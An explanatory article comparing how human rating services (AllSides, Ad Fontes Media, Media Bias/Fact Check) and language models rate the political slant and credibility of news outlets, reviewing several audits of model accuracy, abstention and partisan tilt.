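# How reliably AI systems rate the political slant of news, and how their ratings affect readers

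## How human raters and AI systems assign a political slant

The political slant, or lean, of a news outlet or story is the side of a left-right scale that its selection of facts and its wording favour. Several American organisations publish slant ratings for thousands of outlets, and researchers, university libraries, advertisers and news apps rely on them. Most of these ratings are human-coded, meaning that analysts, editors or panels of readers assign them by following a stated method. Anyone can now also ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a rating and get one in seconds. It may be an outlet-level rating, which is one score for a whole publication, or an article-level rating, which scores a single story on its own text. Researchers usually check the AI's rating against a human one, so the result depends heavily on how people made the human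 rating.

### Slant and credibility

A credibility rating is a judgement of how accurate and trustworthy a source is, whatever its slant, so a slanted source can still be rated as accurate. Media Bias/Fact Check's entry *US News World Report* rates the American news publisher's slant at -2.6 on a scale from -10 (left) to +10 (right), because the publisher's choice of stories slightly favours the left. The same entry rates its factual reporting High because of its sourcing and clean fact-check record.

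An outlet can also be near the centre and unreliable. Ad Fontes Media, a company that scores outlets on slant and reliability, described such a case in Poynter (2023), a journalism institute's publication. Its analysts found that some episodes of Joe Rogan's podcast slanted strongly right and others strongly left, so the podcast's average was near the middle, slightly closer to it than The Wall Street Journal's. The Journal scored far higher on reliability.

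AllSides labels outlets from Left to Right and does not rate accuracy. Media Bias/Fact Check does rate accuracy, but its credibility label reflects slant as well. The formula in its *Methodology* gives an outlet credibility points for factual reporting, for traffic and age, and for being near the centre, with three points for Least Biased, two for Left-Center or Right-Center, and one for Left or Right. A small, young outlet with a High factual record and no points for traffic would get six points and "High" credibility if it were rated Least Biased, but four points and "Medium" credibility if it were rated Left or Right.

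### How three services reach a rating

AllSides wants its ratings to express "the average judgment of all Americans", so it uses both trained reviewers and ordinary readers. It scores each outlet from -6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). Center runs from -0.99 to +0.99, Lean Left and Lean Right extend to 2.99 on either side, and Left and Right cover the rest.

AllSides can arrive at an outlet's rating in several ways. In an Editorial Review, six to nine people from the left, centre and right look through the outlet's homepage, headlines, photos and articles, going back as far as six months. They discuss what they found and each give a number, and AllSides takes a weighted average. The panel can override the average only if every panelist present agrees on the new figure. In a Blind Bias Survey, AllSides removes the branding from headlines and articles and asks members of the public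 to rate them. It averages the answers within each of five groups, from self-described Left to self-described Right, and then across the groups, so that a surplus of left-leaning volunteers doesn't skew the result. The lightest procedure is an Independent Review, in which one reviewer reads some content and comes to a general conclusion. Many visitors to the site vote on ratings, but their votes only prompt a new review.

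AllSides (2026) has since added a quicker procedure, the Editorial Review Survey. Six reviewers separately assess 15 headlines and 7 full articles, sampled at random from the outlet's homepage over several days, and the articles count for more. The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump, was the first outlet reviewed this way, in December 2025. Its rating moved from Lean Right to Left (-3.57). The pieces that reviewers cited as Left included attacks on Trump's security and immigration policies. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the site had moved that far or whether opposition to Trump now counts as left.

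Ad Fontes Media began in 2016 as the hobby of a patent lawyer, Vanessa Otero, who rated the first outlets herself. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes its current method, which uses the article as the basic unit. Staff choose at least 15 articles from each written source, preferring those that the publisher displays most prominently. Three analysts, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning, meet on a video call. Each reads the article alone and gives it two scores: bias from -42 (left) to +42 (right), and reliability from 0 to 64. For bias, they weigh the political positions that the article advocates, its language, and what it leaves out compared with other coverage. If the three scores lie within eight points of each other, the company uses their average. If not, the analysts discuss the article and may revise their scores.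 If the scores are still too far apart, the article goes to a second panel.

The outlet's score is a weighted average of its articles' scores, with more weight given to strongly slanted pieces. The company does not publish the formula. Opinion pages therefore count heavily, and Otero and colleagues attribute the leftward score of The New York Times and the rightward score of The Wall Street Journal largely to them. AllSides avoids this problem by rating some papers' news and opinion pages separately. Its *Media Bias Chart* (2019), which the company keeps up to date, lists the Journal's news pages as Center, the Times's news pages as Lean Left and the Times's opinion pages as Left.

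Ad Fontes anchors its scale to American politicians, drawing the line between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" on each side at the current positions of that party's median leaders. If those leaders' positions shift, an article's score can change even though its text hasn't. The paper describes nine categories of 12 units each, or 108 units in total, but the scale runs from -42 to +42, which is only 84. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* reports that more than 94,600 articles and episodes have human ratings. Those ratings make up the public chart, and the company sells business customers scores that combine human and AI work.

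At Media Bias/Fact Check, one primary editor, rather than a balanced panel, has the final say on ratings. Researchers, contractors and volunteers can contribute evidence, and the service uses AI tools only for light copyediting. The editor reviews at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, then scores the outlet from -10 to +10 on four measures: economic ideology (35 per cent of the final score), social values (35 per cent), balance in straight news (15 per cent) and editorial bias (15 per cent). In the service's own example, an outlet scores -2.5, -7.5, -5 and 0 on these measures. Its weighted average is about -4.3, which falls in the Left-Center band (-2.0 to -4.9).

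Ideology makes up 70 per cent of the total score, and even the most lopsided news reporting can shift that score by no more than 1.5 points. Ad Fontes and AllSides instead build their ratings from what reviewers see in the articles themselves.

### Inferring slant from who shares the links

Researchers often want slant scores for thousands of websites that no panel of raters has read, and one way to get them is to look at each site's audience instead of its content. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* to score the sites that turned up in people's search results. They used a large panel of Twitter accounts matched to US voter registration records, so they knew which users were registered Democrats or Republicans. For each website, they compared the fraction of each group that had shared links to it. The resulting score lies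 between -1 (Democratic) and +1 (Republican). They dropped any site with fewer than 50 shares.

*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) points out that a zero on this scale is easy to misread. A zero means that members of the two groups are equally likely to share the site. Suppose the panel has 6,000 Democrats and 4,000 Republicans, and 60 of the Democrats and 40 of the Republicans share a newspaper. That is one per cent of each group, so the newspaper scores zero, although most of the people sharing it are Democrats.

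The method is attractive because no one has to judge the text. Its weakness is that people also share articles to denounce them, as Robertson's team concedes in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), which uses the same scores. A more basic problem is that the score describes readers rather than the text. A newspaper can attract liberal readers with its foreign coverage or book reviews without favouring their side.

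### Three answers for The Economist

The three services rate The Economist, a British weekly, differently. AllSides' *The Economist* entry rates it -1.40, Lean Left, with medium confidence as of June 2026. Ad Fontes Media's *The Economist Bias and Reliability* gives it -3.05, which the company labels Middle. Media Bias/Fact Check's *The Economist* entry gives it +0.4, Least Biased. Because the scales have different lengths, the scores are easier to compare as shares of the distance from the centre to the end of each scale, which are about 23 per cent left for AllSides, 7 per cent left for Ad Fontes and 4 per cent right for Media Bias/Fact Check. An AI that called the magazine centrist would agree with Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check but not with AllSides.

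None of the three has made an obvious mistake. The magazine is classically liberal and favours free trade and open immigration. Media Bias/Fact Check notes that it leans right on economics but supports social liberalism and a carbon tax. A formula that gives economics and social values equal weight will tend to score this mixture near zero, while reviewers who respond mainly to social questions would put the magazine on the left. AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check both mention a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of the magazine's audience was mostly or consistently liberal, but they label the magazine differently. The Economist studied partisan language in American media at the end of 2023 and reported that the same method put its own coverage very close to the centre.

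The outlet's single score also covers articles with widely varying scores. Among the 25 recent articles that Ad Fontes Media lists, a piece on global warming and Europe's heatwave scored -11.33 and one on the slowness of the European Union scored +2.67. Quite a few scored exactly zero.

The same service can get different results from different methods. In AllSides's blind survey of May 2022, readers rated Politico 0.09, almost exactly centre. An AllSides panel then kept the existing Lean Left rating because panelists see far more of an outlet's content over a longer time. That reason is fair, but the panelists, unlike the survey's readers, also knew they were reading Politico. The name of an outlet or author, which researchers call a source cue, can change a judgement even when the text stays the same, so it may have affected the panel's rating. Readers' own politics matter too. AllSides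 found that 465 people in a 2025 survey rated Blaze Media Right (3.80) on average, but those who described themselves as Right placed it nearer the centre than the other groups did.

### How far the human raters agree

Researchers usually measure agreement on the slant of whole outlets with the Spearman correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two raters' orderings of the same items match. If a panel orders four outlets from left to right as A, B, C, D and a model orders them A, C, B, D, the correlation is 0.8 instead of 1.

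Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes seem to rank outlets in a similar order. For *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), two annotators scored 15 articles from each of eight outlets on a scale from far left to far right. The order of the outlets' average scores correlated at 0.96 with Media Bias/Fact Check across seven of the outlets and at 0.90 with Ad Fontes across all eight. With seven outlets, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.96. Both services' rankings are close to the annotators', so they cannot be far from each other, at least on these outlets. However, the sample is tiny and includes easy cases such as Fox News and Esquire.

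A rank correlation also leaves out how far left or right each outlet is rated. Fox News scores 8.0 out of 10 on Media Bias/Fact Check and 11.24 out of 42 on Ad Fontes, which is four-fifths of the way to the right-hand end of one scale but about a quarter of the way on the other. The services can agree that Fox is to the right of nearly every other outlet while drawing the lines between centre, lean and extreme in quite different places, and those lines determine the label a reader sees.

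Agreement is much lower on small pieces of text. The standard statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by chance. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two people each label five of ten stories left and five right, they would agree on about five by chance. If they agree on eight, that is three of the five possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 0.6.

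In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), five annotators judged each of 430 single facts from news stories as biased or neutral, using a written manual that drew its kinds of bias from AllSides. Their agreement was 0.458 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The paper cites one dataset in which experts labelling sentences reached about 0.4 on a similar measure, and another in which crowd workers agreed no more than expected by chance. These raters only had to decide whether a passage was biased, not in which direction, so the figures do not translate directly into agreement about left and right. They do suggest that people often disagree about whether a short text is biased, and that a model which disagrees with one annotator may be behaving much like another annotator.

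### What critics say

Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) make the harshest criticism of Media Bias/Fact Check in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, objecting that scholars treat one person's opinions as a dataset. They find that the service uses a 20-point scale internally, while its method page lists seven bands and the data that researchers download has five. Several of the bands differ in width without explanation, and the data file includes labels such as "satire" and "pro-science" that aren't positions on a left-right scale. They also argue that the ratings reflect hegemony, the common sense that a ruling class has made familiar, and that researchers mistake this familiarity for accuracy.

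The complaints about the scales are mostly sound, but Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues are wrong that the original scale never reaches users. The service prints the underlying number on individual pages, such as 0.4 for The Economist. Media Bias/Fact Check replies that no accepted scientific formula for bias exists and that it offers structured human assessments. The larger charge is harder to settle with data. High correlations between services don't answer it, because raters who shared the same conventional picture of the press would also be expected to agree. The charge would also apply to AllSides, which says it aims to capture what Americans on average perceive.

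Outside experts interviewed by Poynter (2021) praised the published methods of AllSides and Ad Fontes, but one thought that an outlet's accountability, reliability and resources would tell readers more than its bias. She also saw little point in rating local news for bias, since local outlets answer to communities with different politics. Otero and colleagues list objections they have heard, including that a left-right scale cannot represent every political position and that placing outlets on both sides suggests a false balance.

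So there is no agreed correct rating for an AI to match. Human ratings measure slightly different things: how Americans perceive an outlet, how its articles compare with politicians' positions, which ideology it promotes, and who shares it.

### What an AI rater gets to see

An AI rating depends first on what the model receives. The simplest input is only the outlet's name or web address, as in *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), which compares a GPT model's ratings of web domains with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. The model then relies on whatever its training text contained about the outlet, without reading any of its articles. That text may well include the published ratings themselves, so a good match can result from memorization. The training text may contain nothing about an obscure local paper, and some models then decline to answer, which is known as abstention.

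A second option is to supply the text of a story. For *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), researchers collected 9,982 news events from AllSides, each with opening paragraphs from a left, a centre and a right outlet. ChatGPT's scores generally followed the AllSides labels, placing paragraphs from left-labelled outlets further left than those from centrist ones, and paragraphs from right-labelled outlets further right. This result is encouraging, but it compares a score for a paragraph with a label for a whole publication, and the two may match only loosely, as articles in The Economist show. If the text names the publication, the name can also affect the score.

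The third input is retrieved background. A program searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the request, such as an "about" page, ownership records or recent headlines. This should help most with outlets the model does not know, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because the search may return an AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check page and the model can simply repeat its label.

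### Prompted models and trained classifiers

There are two main ways to turn a language model into a rater. The first is to prompt it. The researcher describes the task to an unmodified general-purpose model in ordinary words, for instance by asking for a number between -6 and +6 and a reason. This takes minutes and needs no labelled data. However, what the model rates as "left" depends on its training and the wording of the prompt, so it can change with a new model version or a new sentence in the prompt.

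The second approach is to train a classifier. The researcher collects many labeled articles, runs them through a smaller model and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Once those numbers are fixed, the same text normally gets the same score every time. But the classifier does only this one task, and it cannot take instructions or explain its scores. Its scores also reflect the assumptions of the people who labeled the articles.

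A classifier can also learn to recognise the outlet, from features such as house style, instead of learning slant. If every article from an outlet has the same label in training, recognising the outlet is enough to predict the label. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own slant classifier, which is built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. As a check, the researchers compared the classifier's scores with article-level ratings that people had made for an earlier study by Budak and colleagues. Of three text-based methods, the classifier had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ratings, which suggests that it had learned at least some of what people mean by slant.

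When a system has to choose a category instead of a number, researchers often report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts each category equally. Each category's F1 combines the share of stories given that label that deserved it with the share of stories deserving the label that got it, and is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores. If a model labels ten stories centrist when eight are centrist, one is left and one is right, its accuracy is 80 per cent. Its F1 is 0.89 for the centre and zero for left and right, so its macro-F1 is only 0.30. Calling too many stories centrist is known as centre collapse, and accuracy can stay high despite it when most of the test stories are centrist.

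## Audits that ask a model to rate an outlet from its name

The easiest way to get a slant rating is to give a language model an outlet's web address and ask for a label. Researchers audit this method by comparing the model's labels for many outlets with human-coded ones, most often those of Media Bias/Fact Check. Because the model sees only the address, the audit tests what the model learned about the outlets in training.

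### GPT-4 and 5,877 web domains

*LLMs left, right, and center* tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023 on 5,877 web domains from Media Bias/Fact Check's database. The model is now several generations old, and the study is of interest mainly for what it shows about the method. The two researchers asked GPT-4, without internet access, to give each domain one of seven labels, from far-left to far-right, or to return -1 if it had no knowledge of the site. The run took about four hours and cost $9.99.

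The researchers converted both sets of labels to numbers from -3 to +3 and found a Spearman correlation of 0.89, about as high as the correlations between human raters on a handful of well-known outlets. The paper gives the sample size as 5,877, but GPT-4 rated only 1,975 of those outlets (33.6 per cent) and abstained on the rest, and a correlation can only include outlets with both ratings.

### Which outlets GPT-4 left out

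GPT-4's abstentions followed a pattern. If they had been random, the smaller sample would hardly matter, since 1,975 outlets are plenty for estimating a correlation. The table groups the outlets by Media Bias/Fact Check's rating and then by popularity, which the researchers measured with a score based on links between websites. "Near the centre" includes centre-left and centre-right outlets.

| Group | Outlets in the dataset | Outlets with a GPT-4 rating | Share with a rating |
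|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far-left | 556 | 339 | 61% |
| Near the centre | 4,159 | 1,057 | 25% |
| Right or far-right | 1,162 | 579 | 50% |
| Least popular quarter | 1,413 | 95 | 7% |
| Second quarter | 1,487 | 395 | 27% |
| Third quarter | 1,454 | 490 | 34% |
| Most popular quarter | 1,466 | 993 | 68% |
| No popularity score | 57 | 2 | 4% |

Obscurity explains much of this. GPT-4 rated 78 per cent of the magazines but only 19 per cent of the newspapers, many of which are presumably small local titles. But among equally popular outlets, the odds that GPT-4 would abstain were still about nine times higher for an outlet near the centre than for one on the left, and about 25 times higher than for one on the right. A likely reason is that people often write about the politics of partisan outlets but seldom bother to write that a small-town daily is neutral.

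This pattern distorts any picture of the press based on the ratings. In the full dataset, 71 per cent of the outlets are near the centre, but among those that GPT-4 rated, the share is 54 per cent. Someone relying on GPT-4 alone would conclude that almost half of the outlets are clearly on the left or right, when the human-coded figure is 29 per cent.

The researchers tested whether GPT-4 would rate more outlets if they asked it to give reasons. They resubmitted 50 randomly chosen outlets that it had left unrated, and it labeled only two. For the other 48 it cited a lack of information, even though five of them, including the Welsh news site WalesOnline, were in the most popular quarter of outlets.

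A model that returns no rating for an unfamiliar outlet is more useful than one that invents a rating, and the researchers recommend always giving the model that option. But a study can mislead if it reports accuracy without coverage, the share of outlets the model rated. If a model rates 34 of 100 outlets and gets 30 right, its accuracy is 88 per cent on the outlets it rated and 30 per cent on the whole list. The higher figure is more relevant to a reader looking up one famous newspaper, while a researcher who needs a label for every site in a dataset should look at the lower one.

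The study contains a real example of such a drop. The researchers merged the seven labels into two groups, "biased" (left, far-left, right and far-right) and "unbiased" (everything nearer the centre). They measured how well GPT-4 separated the groups using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen outlet from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen outlet from the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.77 on the outlets that GPT-4 rated, but 0.54 when the unrated outlets were included.

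### How large the errors were

On the outlets it did rate, GPT-4 was usually close to Media Bias/Fact Check, differing by an average of 0.45 of a step on a seven-step scale. The average and spread of the differences imply that the two matched exactly on roughly six outlets in ten, and most of the misses were by a single step. GPT-4 put only one outlet at the opposite end of the scale, labelling strategic-culture.org far-left when Media Bias/Fact Check rates it far-right.

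GPT-4's ratings were also 0.08 of a step further left on average. The sample is large enough to rule out chance, but the difference is tiny, about what would result if GPT-4 had rated one outlet in twelve a single step further left and matched the rest exactly.

The correlation was weakest, at 0.64, for the least popular quarter of outlets, where it rests on 95 ratings. GPT-4 rated two of the 57 sites with no popularity score and got one badly wrong, labelling the Opelika-Auburn News, a local paper in Alabama, far-right when Media Bias/Fact Check found no bias. The correlation was highest in the third quarter (0.91) and fell to 0.77 for the most popular outlets. The researchers suggest that famous outlets attract contradictory descriptions. They cite The Economist, which GPT-4 called centre-right although none of the three human rating services places it to the right of centre.

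The paper also reports that the correlation fell sharply within each political group, to 0.61 for outlets near the centre, 0.43 for those on the right and 0.12 for those on the left. The researchers found this unexpected, but much of the drop comes from how a rank correlation is calculated. The left group has only two possible human labels, left and far-left, so most of its outlets are tied with each other, and putting them in order can't raise a model's correlation much. This does not explain the gap between left and right, since both groups have two labels. The 0.89 mostly reflects GPT-4's success in telling left from right, and is little evidence of whether the model can tell a left-leaning outlet from a far-left one.

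### Why another test found models barely better than guessing

A year later, Dolan (2025) reported in *Groundbreaking AI model uncovers hidden patterns of political bias in online news*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, that two language models had rated outlets no better than a program that always guesses the most common label. This seemed to contradict the earlier findings.

In *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025) mainly tried to predict an outlet's slant from its publishing habits, such as the topics it covers, how often and in what tone, using data from GDELT, a database that tracks news around the world. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, with no training on the task, to sort outlets into Media Bias/Fact Check's five categories from left to right. GPT-4o mini chose the correct category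 for 55.5 per cent of outlets and Llama 3.1 for 53.1 per cent. Always answering "least biased" would have scored 45.4 per cent, so both models beat that baseline by eight to ten points, although the paper describes the results as similar.

A correlation of 0.89 and an accuracy of 55 per cent can both be right, because correlation gives credit for near misses while accuracy counts only exact matches. A model that placed every outlet exactly one step too far left would have perfect correlation and zero accuracy. It is fairer to compare exact matches, which were roughly 60 per cent for GPT-4 on seven labels and 55.5 per cent for GPT-4o mini on five, a much smaller gap than 0.89 and 55 per cent suggest.

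The rest of the gap probably comes from how the models handled unfamiliar outlets. GPT-4 abstained on them, so they didn't count towards its score. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 labelled most outlets "least biased", which is centre collapse, and the researchers suspect that many of the outlets were too obscure to feature much in the training data. Defaulting to "least biased" can score well because most obscure outlets are near the centre. Media Bias/Fact Check places 3,102 of the 3,902 outlets that GPT-4 left unrated near the centre, so if GPT-4 had called them all centrist, it would have put 79 per cent of them in the correct third of the spectrum without knowing anything about them.

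The models differed too. GPT-4o mini is a small, cheap model, and Rönnback told PsyPost that her team used the language models in a very straightforward way. A more careful prompt might have given better results.

Rönnback and colleagues trained a neural network that scored 76.5 per cent. That score overstates the advantage of a purpose-built classifier over a general chatbot, because the network's inputs included Media Bias/Fact Check's own credibility rating for each outlet. The service awards credibility points for being near the centre, so the rating partly revealed the slant the network had to predict. Without those inputs, the best classifier scored 72.3 per cent, still well ahead of the language models.

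The same paper reports that Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides give the same label to only 57 per cent of the 293 outlets they both rate. Model scores far above 57 per cent may therefore reflect skill at reproducing one service's habits as well as skill at judging slant. The figure doesn't show that GPT-4o mini is as good as AllSides, because those 293 outlets are a different and probably better-known set than the one the model rated.

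### Whether fact-checkers' criteria help

Giving a model the definitions that human raters use might improve its ratings. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) tried this with the 16 policy areas that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers, including abortion, taxes, gun rights and voter identification. For each outlet, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a separate question about each area. Each question included the service's description of the left-wing and right-wing positions, and GPT-3.5 returned a leaning and a reason.

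A small language model called BERT gave the final rating. The researchers joined GPT-3.5's 16 answers into one text and trained BERT on 80 per cent of the outlets to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's label from that text. On the remaining 20 per cent, BERT chose correctly between left, centre and right 93.5 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 63.6 per cent when it was given only the outlet's name and asked for a direct answer.

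Most of the thirty-point gain came from causes other than the criteria. BERT was trained on the correct labels for more than 1,700 outlets and could learn how the service turns positions into ratings, whereas GPT-3.5 was given no labels. The researchers also tried replacing the service's definitions with 18 questions of their own, on matters such as an outlet's stance on Donald Trump or climate change. The best classifier trained on those answers scored 90.2 per cent. Compared with these questions, the official criteria added between one and five points across the four types of classifier they tried, on a test set of about 430 outlets. They did not test the simplest approach, which is to put the criteria in a prompt and use the model's answer as the rating.

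The three-way test was also easier because it left out the outlets that are hardest to place. It covers 2,142 of the dataset's 3,649 labelled outlets, which is exactly the number labelled left, centre or right, so it omits the 1,507 that Media Bias/Fact Check calls left-center or right-center. Given only an outlet's name, with no criteria or training, Llama 3 70B scored 87.4 per cent on the three-way test and 51.0 per cent on all five categories. The best trained classifier reached 70 per cent on five categories. It used questions the researchers wrote themselves, because Media Bias/Fact Check publishes definitions only for left and right.

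Some of these results call for caution. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B both scored 87 per cent on the three-way test and had almost identical scores in every category, which is surprising for models trained separately by different companies.

Mujahid and colleagues also gave the models summaries of five articles from each outlet, but this did not reliably improve the models' ratings of slant. GPT-3.5's three-way accuracy rose from 63.6 to 73 per cent, while Llama 3 70B's fell from 87.4 to 75 per cent. One article may reveal little about an outlet's politics, and a model can do worse by using it than by relying on the outlet's reputation. As in the GPT-4 study, errors were concentrated among less popular outlets, and the best classifier did better on American outlets than on foreign ones.

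### Credibility ratings from the name alone

Several audits use the same method to ask about credibility instead of slant, and some of them find political slant in the credibility ratings. The largest is Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), which they revised in 2025 to cover nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They asked each model to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, or to return -1 if it had no knowledge of the site. For human ratings, they used a list that other researchers had compiled from six sets of expert ratings, including those of Ad Fontes Media, Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

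Among models from the same company, the larger ones abstained more often and the smaller ones made more mistakes. The researchers read all nine models' answers for 200 randomly chosen sites and counted only unambiguous errors, such as confusing one organisation with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. This kind of mistake is specific to name-only ratings, because checking the homepage would prevent it.

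All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the average correlation between two models was 0.79, while the average correlation between a model and the experts was 0.50. The models' accuracy varied little, from 0.45 for OpenAI's o1-mini and the smallest Llama to 0.55 for GPT-4o. Newer or larger models were not reliably more accurate.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agreement among nine models is stronger evidence than one model's rating only if the models reached their ratings independently, and the figures suggest that they did not.

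If two raters each correlate at 0.50 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, their ratings should correlate with each other at about 0.50 times 0.50, or 0.25. (This rule is exact for ordinary linear correlations and approximate for rank correlations.) The models' ratings actually correlate at 0.79, so if the expert ratings stand for the truth, the models must share many of their errors. A plausible cause, suggested by Yang and Menczer, is that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, and companies train their models on much of the same text. A second model's rating is then a weak check on the first.

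The expert ratings are imperfect too. *LLMs left, right, and center* reports that correlations between expert credibility services range from 0.32 to 0.90. So the models could in principle be right where they disagree with the experts. Agreement between models isn't enough to establish that, because they could share the same mistake. It takes evidence from outside the models, such as a record of corrections or failed fact-checks.

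Prama and Islam (2025) found the same pattern in Bangladesh. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, they asked nine models about the country's 20 most popular outlets and compared the answers with ratings from 32 people in journalism and media studies. The models' credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other and 0.45 with the human ratings. The 0.45 figure is a rough estimate because the sample of outlets was small and the human raters, whom the paper calls experts, were mostly young, many of them students.

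Prama and Islam also asked which party each outlet was aligned with: the Awami League, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party or neither. The majority of the human raters called 19 of the 20 outlets independent. Most models labelled far more outlets partisan, and their labels differed from the human ones for 40 to 80 per cent of outlets. Gemini 1.5 Flash had by far the lowest error rate, 10 per cent according to the paper, because it called every outlet independent, a national version of centre collapse. With 19 independent outlets out of 20, that should give an error rate of 5 per cent, so one of the paper's figures must be wrong.

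Prama and Islam conclude that six of the models favoured the Awami League, because these models gave higher credibility ratings to outlets that the same models had linked to that party. This is weak evidence of partisan bias, because the comparison depends on these party labels, which were probably wrong. The human raters linked only one outlet to the Awami League and none to its rival.

### Assigning the model a party

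Yang and Menczer looked for political slant in the models' credibility ratings of 2,683 sites that also had an audience score, which compares how often registered Democrats and Republicans share a site. The experts, like the models, had rated left-leaning sites higher on average, so Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each site instead of comparing the models' average ratings for the two groups. A model favours the left on this measure if its ratings exceed the experts' by more for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones.

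Seven of the nine models favoured the left in their default settings. The paper's abstract attributes the bias to all nine, but its results list GPT-4 and o1-mini as exceptions. The measure can also show a political bias when a model's ratings differ from the experts' only in how spread out they are. Suppose the experts give a left-leaning site 0.8 and a right-leaning site 0.6, while a model with no political preference gives them 0.9 and 0.5 because it uses more of the scale. The model would appear to favour the left, even though it ranks the two sites in the same order as the experts.

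In the next experiment, which is less open to this objection, the researchers told each model in its prompt that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. The Republican role tilted the ratings of all nine models towards right-leaning sites, and the Democratic role tilted all but o1-mini's towards left-leaning ones. With the Independent role, five models had no significant tilt and four still leaned left, though less than with the Democratic role. So a single sentence can change which outlets a model rates as trustworthy. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics could shift its ratings in the same way without being asked.

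Earlier research found that averaging Democrats' and Republicans' credibility judgements brings them close to those of experts, so Yang and Menczer averaged the models' ratings across roles. In most cases the average was closer to the experts' ratings than either partisan role was, but the plain Independent role did about as well. The Independent role did best for four models and the average of all three roles did best for another four, with marginal differences. Averaging can cancel out the tilt that the roles introduced, but it can't remove an error that all the roles share or supply knowledge about an outlet that the model lacks.

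It is also unclear whether the models' leftward tilt made them inaccurate. A stronger tilt was associated with lower accuracy among the settings that favoured the right, but there was no significant relationship among those that favoured the left.

### Reliable outlets on the right

Errors were also uneven in an audit that used a different benchmark, NewsGuard's human ratings. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 the homepage text of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable and where it stood politically. The models correctly flagged 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called a third of them unreliable.

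To see which sites the models misjudged most, the researchers repeatedly sampled 40 sites from each combination of political orientation and reliability. All three models called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. When the models listed the words they had based their ratings on, "Trump" was among the most common for unreliable sites, and "local news" was a frequent reason for calling a site reliable. A model that treats political vocabulary as a sign of unreliability will mark down careful partisan outlets as well as careless ones.

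Something similar may explain how the models rated outlets in the middle of the credibility scale. Among the sites that both they and Media Bias/Fact Check rated, the models agreed with the service on more than 90 per cent of those with High or Low credibility. But GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of the Medium ones unreliable, and Llama 3.1 called 66 per cent of them unreliable. Under the service's formula, an outlet with a good factual record can be rated Medium because it is small and slanted. The models had no way to express that because they had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable".

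The slant labels were more accurate than the reliability ratings. Loru and colleagues report that the labels agreed strongly with those of both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. A model can therefore correctly place an outlet on the right and still rate its reliability unfairly.

### Which people the ratings resemble

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) examined whether models' ratings of news outlets match those of both experts and ordinary readers. It compared three downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss-120b, with Media Bias/Fact Check and with survey respondents from different political camps. The researchers chose 27 American and 20 German outlets for which they could find both kinds of rating. They asked the models for slant and credibility separately, in English and in German, using two phrasings and repeating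 each prompt ten times.

The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the three models for the American outlets. The public's slant ratings come from AllSides surveys, and the trust ratings from the polling company YouGov.

| Human ratings | Slant | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Democrats | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Independents | 0.74 to 0.76 | -0.05 to 0.14 |
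| Republicans | 0.67 to 0.70 | -0.24 to -0.01 |

Republicans and Democrats put American outlets in a similar order from left to right, and the models' order resembles both. With 27 outlets, the small gap between the parties could easily be noise. The models' credibility ratings correlate weakly with those of Democrats and not at all with those of Republicans. Americans largely agree about which outlets are on the left but disagree about which ones to trust, so a model can match the public much more easily on slant than on credibility.

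The models' credibility ratings resemble Democrats' partly because the experts' ratings do. Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and at -0.47 with Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent left-wing bias may be closeness to expert opinion. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but a Republican who thinks the experts are biased has no reason to accept a model because it agrees with them. The paper's markers of statistical significance are also hard to rely on. The paper marks a correlation of -0.24 between Llama and Republicans as significant but not the -0.47 between the experts and Republicans, which is possible only if the two calculations used different numbers of data points.

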